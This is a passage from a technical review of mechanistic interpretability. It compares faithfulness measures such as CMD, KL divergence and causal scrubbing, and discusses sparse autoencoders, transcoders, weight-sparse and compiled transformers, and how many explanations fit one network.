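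CMD comes closer to measuring fidelity than CPR, but it compares averages. Arad and colleagues accurately describe it as a test of whether circuits prefer the correct answer as strongly as the full model does. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) equates a faithfulness of 1 with identical behaviour. That is too strong, because two systems can have the same average and differ on many inputs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports only CMD for its comparison on Llama 3.1.

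The distinction matters for models that make many errors. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 produced the right name for only 71% of the benchmark's indirect-object sentences. Several methods found circuits for it with a CMD of 0.01, but that score does not show whether those circuits fail on the same sentences as the model.

A separate part of the benchmark tests where a model stores particular variables. It largely avoids the conflict because Mueller and colleagues leave out every example on which the model answers wrongly, for either the original input or a counterfactual. They suggest that later versions could also try to explain the errors.

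### Loss or distance from the original output?

A reader of the causal scrubbing posts questioned their reliance on loss. Suppose a network has learned to output $\sin(x)$, and researchers test a hypothesis about it on unusual data where every correct label is 0. The network's mean squared error over a full cycle is ½. If scrubbing turns the output into $\cos(x)$, the error is still ½, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. But the scrubbed network computes a different function, and the mean squared distance between the two outputs is 1. The reader proposed measuring this distance as well as the loss recovered, and favouring hypotheses that do well on both.

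A co-author replied that researchers can choose what to explain. The method works with any function of the model's output, so someone who wants to know why the network outputs $\sin(x)$ can use the distance from $\sin(x)$ instead of the loss. Using the ordinary loss means explaining why the network does as well or as badly as it does on this data, and $\cos(x)$ does equally badly.

The reader was not satisfied, because a researcher studying an unfamiliar network does not know in advance that it computes $\sin(x)$. However, the original outputs are always available for comparison. The reader also noted that the two measures converge as the network's loss approaches zero.

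The co-author's main objection to output distance was that an explanation would have to account for noise. An explanation of a network with random, untrained weights, for example, would have to reproduce all its arbitrary outputs, even though the network does nothing interesting. This is a good reason to prefer loss when the aim is to understand why a network succeeds, but a weaker one when the aim is to predict where it fails, because what looks like noise may include those failures.

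The co-author also gave an example in which output distance fails. Two components each add $\sin(x)$ and a third subtracts it, so the network outputs $\sin(x)$. A circuit with only one of the positive components matches the output perfectly but omits the other two. It also passes the 2022 test of completeness, because if we set the omitted components to zero and remove the remaining one from both the circuit and the network, both output 0. Resampling the two omitted components from different inputs, $a$ and $b$, would expose the omission, because the output would then be $\sin(x) + \sin(a) - \sin(b)$.

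Output distance would have shown that the reader's hypothesis was false, but loss would not have, so both are worth measuring. The co-author agreed that comparing outputs gives fewer false positives, and advised being suspicious of any circuit that does well on one metric and badly on all the others.

### One small network under several measures

A network with three inputs, each 0 or 1, makes the differences easy to calculate. The target is $x_1$ XOR $x_2$, which is 1 if exactly one of the first two inputs is 1. The third input should not matter. The network has three units:

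- $p = x_1$ AND NOT $x_2$
- $q = x_2$ AND NOT $x_1$
- $v = x_1$ AND $x_2$ AND $x_3$

It outputs 1 if any of them is 1. The units $p$ and $q$ compute the target together, and $v$ causes an error:

| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | Target | $p$ | $q$ | $v$ | Network | Network with $v = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, either | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, either | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
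| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If all eight inputs are equally common, the network's accuracy is 7/8. With every unit set to zero, it always outputs 0 and is right half the time, so the baseline for the normalised score is 1/2. To calculate a loss and a KL divergence too, suppose the network assigns a probability of 90% to whichever answer it outputs.

If the circuit consists of $p$ and $q$, we can replace $v$ with zero, with its value on a random input, or with its value on the input with $x_1$ and $x_2$ both flipped. The last option is a fixed counterfactual, and flipping both leaves the right answer unchanged.

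| Test | Accuracy | Normalised score | Loss | Agreement with the network | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 7/8 | 100% | 0.38 | 8/8 | 0 |
| $v$ set to zero | 8/8 | 133% | 0.11 | 7/8 | 0.22 |
| $v$ from a random input | 15/16 | 117% | 0.24 | 27/32 | 0.27 |
| $v$ from the flipped input | 7/8 | 100% | 0.38 | 6/8 | 0.44 |

The circuit with $v$ set to zero has the best accuracy and loss, but no version does better than the intact network on agreement or KL divergence. The circuit scores 133% because it leaves out $v$, the unit that causes the error, so someone who studied only $p$ and $q$ would not learn that the network fails on 1, 1, 1.

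The last row, which keeps 1/2 as the baseline, shows that the normalised score can be perfect even when the match is poor. Taking $v$ from the flipped input corrects the error on 1, 1, 1 but creates a new one on 0, 0, 1. The number of errors is unchanged, so every task metric in the table is identical to the network's, although the outputs differ on a quarter of all inputs.

CMD has a similar weakness. With the other units set to zero, $p$ alone has a normalised score of 67%, and $p$ and $q$ together have 133%. Both are 33 points from 100%, so they contribute equally to CMD. But $p$ alone agrees with the network on 5/8 of the inputs, while the pair agrees on 7/8.

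The network also suggests why ACDC recovered the negative heads only at small thresholds. Setting $v$, the unit behind the error, to zero raises the KL divergence by 0.22, while setting $p$ or $q$ to zero raises it by 0.44. A search with a threshold between these values would keep $p$ and $q$ and discard $v$, as would a search for the best accuracy. The threshold must be below 0.22 to keep $v$.

### A false account that gives the right answers

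Without $v$, the network outputs $p$ OR $q$ and never makes a mistake. The circuit of $p$ and $q$ is then perfect by every measure in the last table, but these measures still do not test what anyone believes about the two units.

Suppose someone claims that $p$ carries $x_1$ AND $x_2$, that $q$ carries $x_1$ OR $x_2$, and that the network outputs 1 when $q$ is 1 and $p$ is 0. This is another correct way to calculate XOR, so the account's accuracy and fidelity are both 100%, even though it is wrong about what both units carry.

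Causal scrubbing can detect this. According to the account, we may replace $p$ with its value on any input that has the same $x_1$ AND $x_2$, and $q$ with its value on any input that has the same $x_1$ OR $x_2$. In reality, $p$ is 1 only on the input 1, 0, and $q$ is 1 only on 0, 1. If we draw the two replacements independently, we get:

| $x_1, x_2$ | Inputs that may supply $p$ | Inputs that may supply $q$ | Chance of the right output |
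|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 00, 01, 10 | 00 | 2/3 |
| 0, 1 | 00, 01, 10 | 01, 10, 11 | 5/9 |
| 1, 0 | 00, 01, 10 | 01, 10, 11 | 5/9 |
| 1, 1 | 11 | 01, 10, 11 | 2/3 |

The average accuracy is 11/18, or 61%. Guessing would give 50%, so the false account recovers only 22% of the gap between chance and the network's perfect accuracy. The true account recovers 100%, because it permits only swaps that leave $p$ and $q$ unchanged.

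Drawing the replacements independently is essential. If both came from one input with the same AND and OR values as the original, the only possible exchange would be between (0, 1) and (1, 0). The network outputs 1 on both, so the false account would also score 100%.

Even with scrubbing, we still have to choose whether to compare the result with the target or with the network. If we put $v$ back and test an account that describes $p$ and $q$ correctly but treats $v$ as unimportant, scrubbing replaces $v$ with its value on a random input. As before, the account scores 117% on the task but agrees with the network on only 27/32 of the inputs.

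The table below compares the measures, with examples from this network where it has one.

| Measure | What researchers run | What they compare it with | What they change inside the network | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The explanation | The correct answers | Nothing, if the explanation runs on its own | The network's own errors, such as the one on 1, 1, 1 |
| Fidelity | The explanation and the network | The network's answer to each input | Nothing, if the explanation runs on its own | How the network reaches its answers: the false account of $p$ and $q$ scores 100% |
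| Normalised faithfulness score | The network with only the circuit intact | The intact model's average performance, relative to a baseline | Everything outside the circuit | Errors on different inputs: taking $v$ from the flipped input scores 100% |
| KL divergence | The network with only the circuit intact | The intact model's probabilities on each input | Everything outside the circuit | The role of each part, and omitted parts that cancel each other |
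| CPR and CMD | Circuits of many sizes | The intact model's average performance, relative to a baseline | Everything outside each circuit | Whether the circuits and the model fail on the same inputs |
| Causal scrubbing with loss recovered | The network with swapped activations | The correct labels, relative to the intact model's loss and a baseline | Activations inside and outside the circuit, wherever the hypothesis permits a swap | Omitted parts that harm the task: calling $v$ unimportant scores 117% when accuracy replaces loss |

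## How much of a model's behaviour present explanations recover

Researchers can check an explanation of a three-input network against every answer the network gives, but a language model has too many possible answers to list, so they report a score on a sample of text. The main published scores range from 10% to almost 99%, and much of this spread comes from differences in the measure, the baseline and the inputs. For example, an explanation of how a model picks a verb form covers a tiny part of what the model does with ordinary text.

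### Sparse feature circuits

Many single neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward units for an explanation. One hypothesis, *superposition*, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many neurons. To separate the concepts again, researchers train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

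$$x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i v_i$$

Each direction $v_i$ is a *feature*, $f_i$ is its strength on the current input, and $b$ is a constant vector. Most of the strengths are zero. The error $\varepsilon$ is whatever the sum misses.

Marks and colleagues built circuits from such features in Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, for tasks such as preferring "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each layer, and treated both the features and the error terms as possible circuit nodes. On the normalised faithfulness score with mean ablation, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The score covers the model only from layer 2 onwards, because earlier components respond to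 particular words and the test sentences contained different words from those used to find the circuits.

The comparison with neurons favours the features because an error node contributes a whole vector, while a neuron contributes one number, as Marks and colleagues point out. The errors accounted for only 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, but removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how well any circuit could perform. Removing the errors in the attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

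The errors alone were not enough for the task either. Ablating a few nodes of the circuit eliminated the model's performance even when every error term stayed in place. One possible explanation for both results is that the features carry the grammatical number of the subject, while the errors carry more general information that later layers need to work at all.

To explain one type of sentence in detail, Marks and colleagues kept the circuit small enough to annotate by hand. It had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also notes this gap between the circuits that score well and those that people interpreted.

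A similar gap appears in *From Correlation to Cause* (2026). The full SAE explained 99.7% of the variance in one layer's activations at the last token of the "Mary and John" sentences, while the fifteen features that the researchers had identified as carrying information about names explained 30.7%. The remaining variance may have nothing to do with choosing a name, so the 30.7% does not measure how much of the task they understood. The 99.7% does not measure the success of the interpretation either, because most of the SAE's features are uninterpreted.

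### Choosing the score first and measuring the size

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers at OpenAI chose a target score in advance and measured how small a circuit could reach it. They also made the model sparse by repeatedly setting all but the largest weights to zero while training it on Python code. The sparsest models kept only about one weight in 1,000. Each neuron then had few connections, so the model had less opportunity to spread a concept over many neurons.

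They tested 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, fixing every node outside the circuit at its average over the training text. A loss of 0.15 means the model typically gives the right answer a probability of 86%, while a coin toss between the two answers has a loss of 0.69. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) transformer with a similar loss on the training text.

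The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, so the circuit explains one use of these components and leaves the other 32 edges unexplained.

Another circuit closes nested lists. It estimates the nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause an error. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The circuit therefore helped predict where the network goes wrong. Zhou and Bewley both wanted this from an explanation, and a high score on correct answers cannot show that an explanation provides it.

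The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, so they will probably never replace the models people use. The researchers therefore also trained sparse models together with *bridges*, which translate between a sparse model's activations and those of an existing dense model. In two tasks, changing one node in the sparse model and translating the change to the dense model moved the dense model's answer in the expected direction, though less strongly in one task. This links particular nodes to the dense model's behaviour but does not show what percentage of that behaviour they explain.

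### Replacing activations on general text

The 87% figure for the indirect-object circuit and the causal scrubbing scores for parentheses also come from narrow tasks. On general text, researchers can test a sparse autoencoder by replacing the model's activations with its reconstructions and measuring how much the next-token loss rises.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) measured how much of GPT-4's performance remained when they replaced its residual stream with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. They applied their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features, five sixths of the way through the model. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, relative to a baseline that set the residual stream to zero. But the loss with this substitution was what they would expect from a language model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's computation. They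 preferred the second figure because zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a very poor explanation scores well by comparison.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin, Sharkey and their colleagues (2026) split a model's weights, rather than its activations, into many simple pieces. The original model had a loss of 2.71. When they randomly ablated pieces according to how little each mattered for the input, the loss rose to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after 26.9% of its training computation.

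Loss recovered, as in causal scrubbing, is the share of the gap between a baseline's loss and the model's that the explanation closes. With losses of 2.84 and 2.71, it depends heavily on the baseline. The baselines below are illustrative, and the second assumes a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens:

| Baseline | Baseline loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| A damaged model that is confidently wrong | 15.00 | 98.9% |
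| Equal probability for every token | 10.82 | 98.4% |
| A guess from the frequency of each token | 7.00 | 97.0% |
| The same model early in its training | 3.00 | 55.2% |

The explanation is the same in every row. A rise of 0.13 in the loss equals the improvement from the last 73% of this model's training computation. It is small compared with the 8 units that separate the model from a uniform guess because most of those units come from things that any language model learns early, such as which words are common, and later progress is slower.

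The computation figure is more informative than the percentages, but it is hard to compare across studies. Braun and colleagues note that few studies report it. Their 26.9% refers to a point on the original model's own training curve, whereas Gao and colleagues' 10% refers to the training of a comparable language model, and Gao and colleagues' SAE replaced activations at only one layer. The figure also changes with the test. Braun and colleagues recovered about 82% of the computation when they kept all the pieces except a leftover component that they had trained to be unimportant.

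A percentage close to 100 also leaves little room to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), training one SAE on ten times as much randomly selected data raised its loss-recovered score only from 0.972 to 0.977, while its score for avoiding *absorption* fell from 0.892 to 0.809. Absorption occurs when a general feature, such as one for US cities, fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature, such as one for New York, activates instead.

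### The replacement model in circuit tracing

An SAE reconstructs an activation but does not describe how the model calculated it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces the MLP calculations with *transcoders*, which read an MLP layer's input and reproduce its output with a few active features. In the *cross-layer* version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting these features for all the MLPs gives a *replacement model*, which keeps the original attention heads.

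Researchers at Anthropic checked how often the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's, which is fidelity in the same sense as for an extracted automaton. With 10 million features, the replacement model for an 18-layer transformer matched the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still gives about 50% for complete replacement.

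The choice of prompts makes the 50% figure harder to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts on which the original model was right but gave the right token a probability below 80%. They did this to exclude uninteresting tokens, and the figure for unfiltered text would probably be higher. Because the original model is right on every prompt in the set, fidelity and accuracy are the same number here, and the 50% does not measure whether the replacement model repeats the original's mistakes.

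Agreement can be much higher on a narrow set of prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) tested replacement models on 50 prompts for each stage of the memory tasks it studied. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the replacement's top token matched the original model's 98.7% of the time. This supports using the replacement model for those tasks, but it doesn't show that transcoders have improved since the 50% result, because the models, transcoders and prompts all differ.

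Ameisen and colleagues study a single prompt by building a *local* replacement model. They fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model and add an *error node* wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output. The local model matches the original exactly because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss. In the same way, an automaton that often disagreed with its network would reach 100% fidelity on a test set if it came with a correction for every string on which the two differed.

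Two scores measure how much of the output depends on the corrections. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that runs from the prompt's words through features rather than starting at an error node. The more lenient *completeness score* gives partial credit for nodes whose inputs are mostly features. For one example prompt, cross-layer transcoders scored 0.61 on replacement and 0.80 on completeness, while ordinary transcoders with the same total number of features scored 0.37 and 0.78. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports about 0.8 on replacement and 0.95 on completeness for two small models, GPT-2 and a Llama model with one billion parameters. Ameisen and colleagues measured a reconstruction error of 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for the much more capable Claude 3.5 Haiku, even though Haiku's transcoder had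 three times as many features.

Reconstruction error is also an unreliable guide to behaviour. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each MLP layer and trained a linear map to adjust the layer's output. This reconstructed the original output less accurately than transcoders did, but the resulting model's predictions were closer to the original's in KL divergence. The comparison may favour the neurons, because they trained the map partly on KL divergence. Still, the percentage of variance explained does not measure the percentage of behaviour recovered. This limits what can be concluded from the best-known early result on a commercial model, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), in which SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet.

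The table sets the main figures side by side, with the narrow tasks first:

| Source | Inputs | Measure | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Subject-verb agreement | Normalised faithfulness | All nodes mean-ablated | Over 50% with under 100 nodes; 21% for an annotated circuit |
| *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* | 20 Python tasks | Circuit size at a loss of 0.15 | A dense model with similar training loss | About 16 times smaller |
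| *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* | Prompts from memory tasks | Same top token | The original model, no baseline | 98.7% |
| Gao and colleagues | General text | Loss recovered at one layer | Residual stream set to zero | 98.2% |
| Gao and colleagues | General text | Equivalent training computation | GPT-4's training | 10% |
| Braun and colleagues | General text | Equivalent training computation | The model's own training curve | 27% to 82%, depending on the ablation |
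| Ameisen and colleagues | General text, where the model is right but unsure | Same top token | The original model, no baseline | 50% |

### Rare inputs

Every figure in the table is an average or a total over many inputs, so an explanation can fail on a rare kind of input with little effect on its figures. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attempt to trick the model into doing something harmful, failing on all such prompts lowers an explanation's top-token agreement by at most 0.01 percentage points.

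Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write a program that searches for passwords, disguising the request with odd spelling and capitals. The model refused. In the graph of its computation, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the features behind the refusal got their input. They suspected that the transcoder did badly because such text was unlike most of its training data. Someone studying how a model recognises disguised requests would learn more from an explanation's score on a set of such requests than from its average score on ordinary text.

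### What the unexplained part might be

The unexplained part could consist of features that a larger dictionary would find, noise that the model doesn't use, structure that the method cannot express, or many small mechanisms with no short description. More than one of these could be true, and there is some evidence for each.

Larger dictionaries reduce the reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues observed this for transcoders, and Gao and colleagues found that an SAE's error falls predictably as the number of features grows. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divided the error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a nonlinear remainder. The size of the nonlinear part was harder to predict from the activation, which suggests that it contains fewer unlearned features. If so, a larger dictionary should mainly reduce the linear part.

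However, adding features to a transcoder may not recover more of the model's own features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer, changing only the random starting values, and counted the features that appeared in both. About 9,800 features recurred when each transcoder had 32,000, and only about 22,000 when each had a million. Most of the additional features therefore depended on the starting values. They may improve the reconstruction without corresponding to anything specific in the layer.

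Gao and colleagues' curves fit much better if the error levels off above zero, however many features the SAE has. They had not expected this, and suggested that activations might contain some unstructured noise. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that further corrections to their pruned neurons improved the reconstruction but not the predictions, which also suggests that part of the error is irrelevant to behaviour.

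But the remainder cannot be only noise, because models do worse without it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that passes its information through named and unnamed concepts, plus a leftover term for everything else. A version trained without the leftover term levelled off at an accuracy of about 0.31, instead of 0.36, on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the right ending for a short text from four options. Guessing would score 0.25, so the version without the leftover term kept only about 55% of the full model's advantage over guessing.

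This result is more convincing than one from deleting the error terms of a finished model, because the researchers trained both versions from the start. Deleting part of a model can damage its performance even if that part carried no useful information, and Marks and colleagues' result for the residual stream may reflect such damage. Resampling the errors from other inputs would be a fairer test.

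There is also direct evidence of structure that current methods cannot express. In the dark matter study, a new SAE trained on the nonlinear part of the error had a higher reconstruction loss and less interpretable features than one trained on the linear part. A sum of a few fixed directions seems to be the wrong form for the nonlinear part.

Attribution graphs take a model's attention patterns as given and do not explain how they form. Suppose Claude 3.5 Haiku has to choose the year the Second World War ended from options labelled A, B and C. According to the graph for this prompt, the model answers "B" because of a feature that is active on the tokens after the correct option. The graph does not explain how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step runs through attention patterns. The replacement score counts only what the transcoders fail to reproduce, so this gap does not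 lower it, and the unexplained share is larger than the error nodes suggest.

Finally, much of what a model does may have no short description. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature in Haiku that makes the model produce the word "during". They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with this word, and no single feature was active on all of them. They also found that Haiku adds two-digit numbers with many partial rules in parallel, such as one for answers near 50 and another for answers ending in 5. Almost none of these rules gives the full answer until the last layers.

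The number of nodes in a graph points the same way. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues removed the least influential nodes at four different thresholds:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

The first 27 nodes account for more than the next 209 together. Later nodes are bound to add less when the most influential come first, and one prompt is weak evidence. But if other prompts show the same pattern, a graph small enough to read will leave out a large share of the computation even when the transcoder captures all the features involved.

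If the unexplained remainder consists of many small mechanisms, a method could recover 100% of a model's behaviour and still explain nothing. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, a sparse autoencoder with unlimited features, only one of which is active at a time. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a separate feature for each, but it would be no easier to understand than a list of the activations. Reports of the percentage recovered should therefore also state the explanation's size.

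Weight-sparse models are some evidence against the pessimistic view, since they do simple tasks with circuits that a person can read in full. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in such models are individually understandable, far more than in a dense model. The length of the description therefore depends partly on training as well as on the task. The OpenAI researchers still thought it possible that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", and 20 binary choices about Python code are too few to settle whether they do.

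## Whether a high score means the right mechanism

Nobody knows the true mechanism of an ordinary language model, so researchers can test whether a high-scoring circuit matches the true mechanism by using models whose mechanism they chose themselves. They can also exhaustively search a small enough network and count how many incompatible explanations get a perfect score.

### Transformers compiled from programs

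*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, without training. Operations that act on each token separately become MLP layers, and operations that move information between positions become attention heads. Each variable in the program gets its own directions in the residual stream, so anyone can look up where the model stores it.

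One of these programs sorts a list of different numbers. For each number, it counts the smaller numbers in the list and then moves the number to the corresponding place. In the list 3, 1, 2, two numbers are smaller than 3, so 3 goes to third place. An attention head and an MLP layer count the smaller numbers, and a second attention head moves each number to its place.

In early attempts to recover such circuits, Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC did poorly on two compiled models in one comparison but beat two rival methods on a model that reverses a list. Miller and colleagues later found that part of the problem was deciding which edges belonged in the correct circuit, because that depends on the ablation even when the program is known.

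*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports perfect recovery on four compiled models. The method counted part of an attention head as in the circuit if it made a non-trivial contribution to the residual stream. Most weights and activations in a compiled model are zero, so active parts are much easier to tell from idle ones than in a trained model. Lindner and colleagues themselves advise treating tests on compiled models as a "minimum bar".

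Lindner and colleagues also tried to make the models more realistic by training a projection that compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions, rewarding the compressed model for matching the original's output at every layer. The compressed sorting model was almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The original had a separate direction for each possible target position, while the compressed model seemed to store the position as a single number. Both apparently count and then move, so only the encoding changed. Still, the compressed model did not preserve the mechanism in the detail the researchers wanted, and they could no longer use the program as an exact description of it.

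### Planted circuits in trained transformers

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to contain known circuits. They took 85 of the circuits from compiled models and the last from a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

An existing training method applies interchange interventions to a transformer and penalises it whenever its output differs from the planted circuit's. Transformers trained this way reached 100% on the interchange test, but parts outside the planted circuit still affected their output.

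Suppose the target is $3x + 2$, and a network computes it by adding 2 to the sum of three units' outputs, $3x$, $x$ and $-x$. The planted circuit contains only the first unit. If we replace this unit's value with its value on another input $x'$, the network outputs $3x' + 2$, as the circuit predicts. This test doesn't reveal the other two units because they cancel. But if we replace only the second unit's value, the output becomes $3x + x' - x + 2$, which is wrong whenever $x'$ differs from $x$.

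Gupta and colleagues therefore added swaps outside the planted circuit and penalised any that changed the answer. In the resulting models, resampling parts outside the circuit had little effect.

Gupta and colleagues then ran five search methods on 16 of these models and measured how well each ranked the planted edges above the others. ACDC did about as well as EAP-IG and significantly better than the other three methods. One of those three was Subnetwork Probing, which learns which components to keep. Earlier tests on circuits found by hand had not clearly shown whether ACDC or Subnetwork Probing was better. On the planted circuits, a randomly chosen ACDC result beat a randomly chosen Subnetwork Probing result about 74% of the time. The way the models were trained may have contributed to ACDC's advantage, because several of the rival methods rely on gradients, and training to 100% on both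 kinds of swap left the gradients very small.

These results concern the ranking of individual edges. Gupta and colleagues did not test whether a faithfulness score ranks the planted circuit above other complete circuits, which is the more direct question. ACDC's success suggests that the effect of removing an edge is a useful guide to whether the edge belongs in the circuit. But the models trained with the older method had a perfect interchange score for a circuit that left out parts affecting the output.

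Here too, the results depended on the type of ablation, since parts outside the planted circuits had an effect under zero ablation, while only parts inside them did under mean ablation. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the planted circuits are not entirely correct, but it also fits the common view that zero ablation is unreliable. Their training allows outside parts to contribute a constant, which zero ablation removes, as it did with component B in the made-up "no 000" model.

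The models are very small and each does a single task. A method that fails on them is unlikely to work on a large language model, but success on them does not guarantee success on a larger model.

### Hypothesis tests on six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, asked what would be true of an ideal circuit and turned the answers into statistical tests:

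- *Equivalence*: the circuit performs as well as the model. On a random input, its chance of outscoring the model should be between 40% and 60%.
- *Independence*: the circuit contains everything relevant to the task. If we remove it, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the intact model's scores on the same inputs.
- *Minimality*: the circuit has no unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and measured how much the score changed when they removed one of the added edges. Removing a real edge should change the score by more than about 90% of these removals do.

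They applied the tests to two circuits built into compiled models and four that researchers had discovered in trained transformers:

| Circuit | Origin | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "x" so far | Built in | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| List reversal | Built in | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Discovered | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Discovered | Fail | Fail | Pass |
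| Indirect object | Discovered | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Discovered | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The built-in circuits passed every test, which is encouraging because a good test should accept a correct circuit. The equivalence test is odd, though, because it counts how often the circuit outscores the model but ignores by how much. It therefore rejects a circuit that always scores slightly lower than the model but accepts one that scores much higher on half the inputs and much lower on the other half.

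A pass also means only that there was no significant evidence against the circuit. A bad circuit could pass if there is too little data, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real problem.

The discovered circuits did much better when compared with random ones. The indirect-object and later-year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% of the model's size, and the induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits 30% of its size. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. The discovered circuits are therefore far from random, but they are not exact. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the later-year circuit and about 20% of the edges of the indirect-object circuit without making either less faithful.

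Like ablation scores, these tests do not check what the edges do, so the induction circuit can do well on them even though the standard account scores low under causal scrubbing.

### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation meets the usual criteria. They trained a small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR so that they could list every circuit. When they ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, 85 computed XOR perfectly.

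A search for ways to label the neurons in these circuits as logic gates found an average of 536 labellings per circuit, and 45,543 in total. For example, suppose two neurons both output 0 on the input 00, 0.5 on 01 and 10, and 1 on 11. If we count any output above 0.25 as "on", both neurons compute OR. If we count only outputs above 0.75, both compute AND. XOR is true when OR is true and AND is false, so we can label the first neuron OR and the second AND, or the reverse. Both labellings fit every activation and give the right answers.

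Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that behave like the algorithms' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. Such interventions can rule out a wrong account, as causal scrubbing did with the false account of XOR in the three-input network. Here, 159 matches had a perfect score, including matches for both algorithms, so the score did not determine which algorithm the network uses or where it runs.

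Some of this variety is trivial. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that you can turn one faithful circuit into another by adding a component that never affects the output. But this doesn't explain how different algorithms can fit the same network.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues went from two to five neurons per hidden layer, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Training the same network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, up to four gates. Networks trained on many tasks may therefore have fewer rival explanations, although the number of gates was small. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone still contained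 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' behaviour.

Omlin and Giles also obtained several automata from one network, but these disagreed on new strings, so further testing could separate them. Méloux and colleagues' explanations agree on all four XOR inputs, so comparing their answers cannot separate them. Omlin and Giles could also choose the smallest automaton. In the XOR experiments, simplicity did not single out one explanation, and finding the smallest circuit in a large network is computationally intractable.

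Méloux and colleagues consider several replies. Researchers could accept more than one explanation if each helps them predict or control the network, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that involve different entities but give the same predictions. They could adopt stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal reason for leaving any part out. Or they could trust only explanations that pass many different tests.

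Accepting several explanations is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict the network's answers, but riskier for someone who plans to edit it. Two explanations that place the same step in different neurons imply different edits, and a perfect score on the swaps tried so far does not guarantee that both edits will work.

### Do repeated searches find the same circuit?

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can repeat a search and compare the results. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a discovered circuit as an estimate from a sample of inputs. It measures how much two circuits with edge sets $E_1$ and $E_2$ overlap by the *Jaccard index*:

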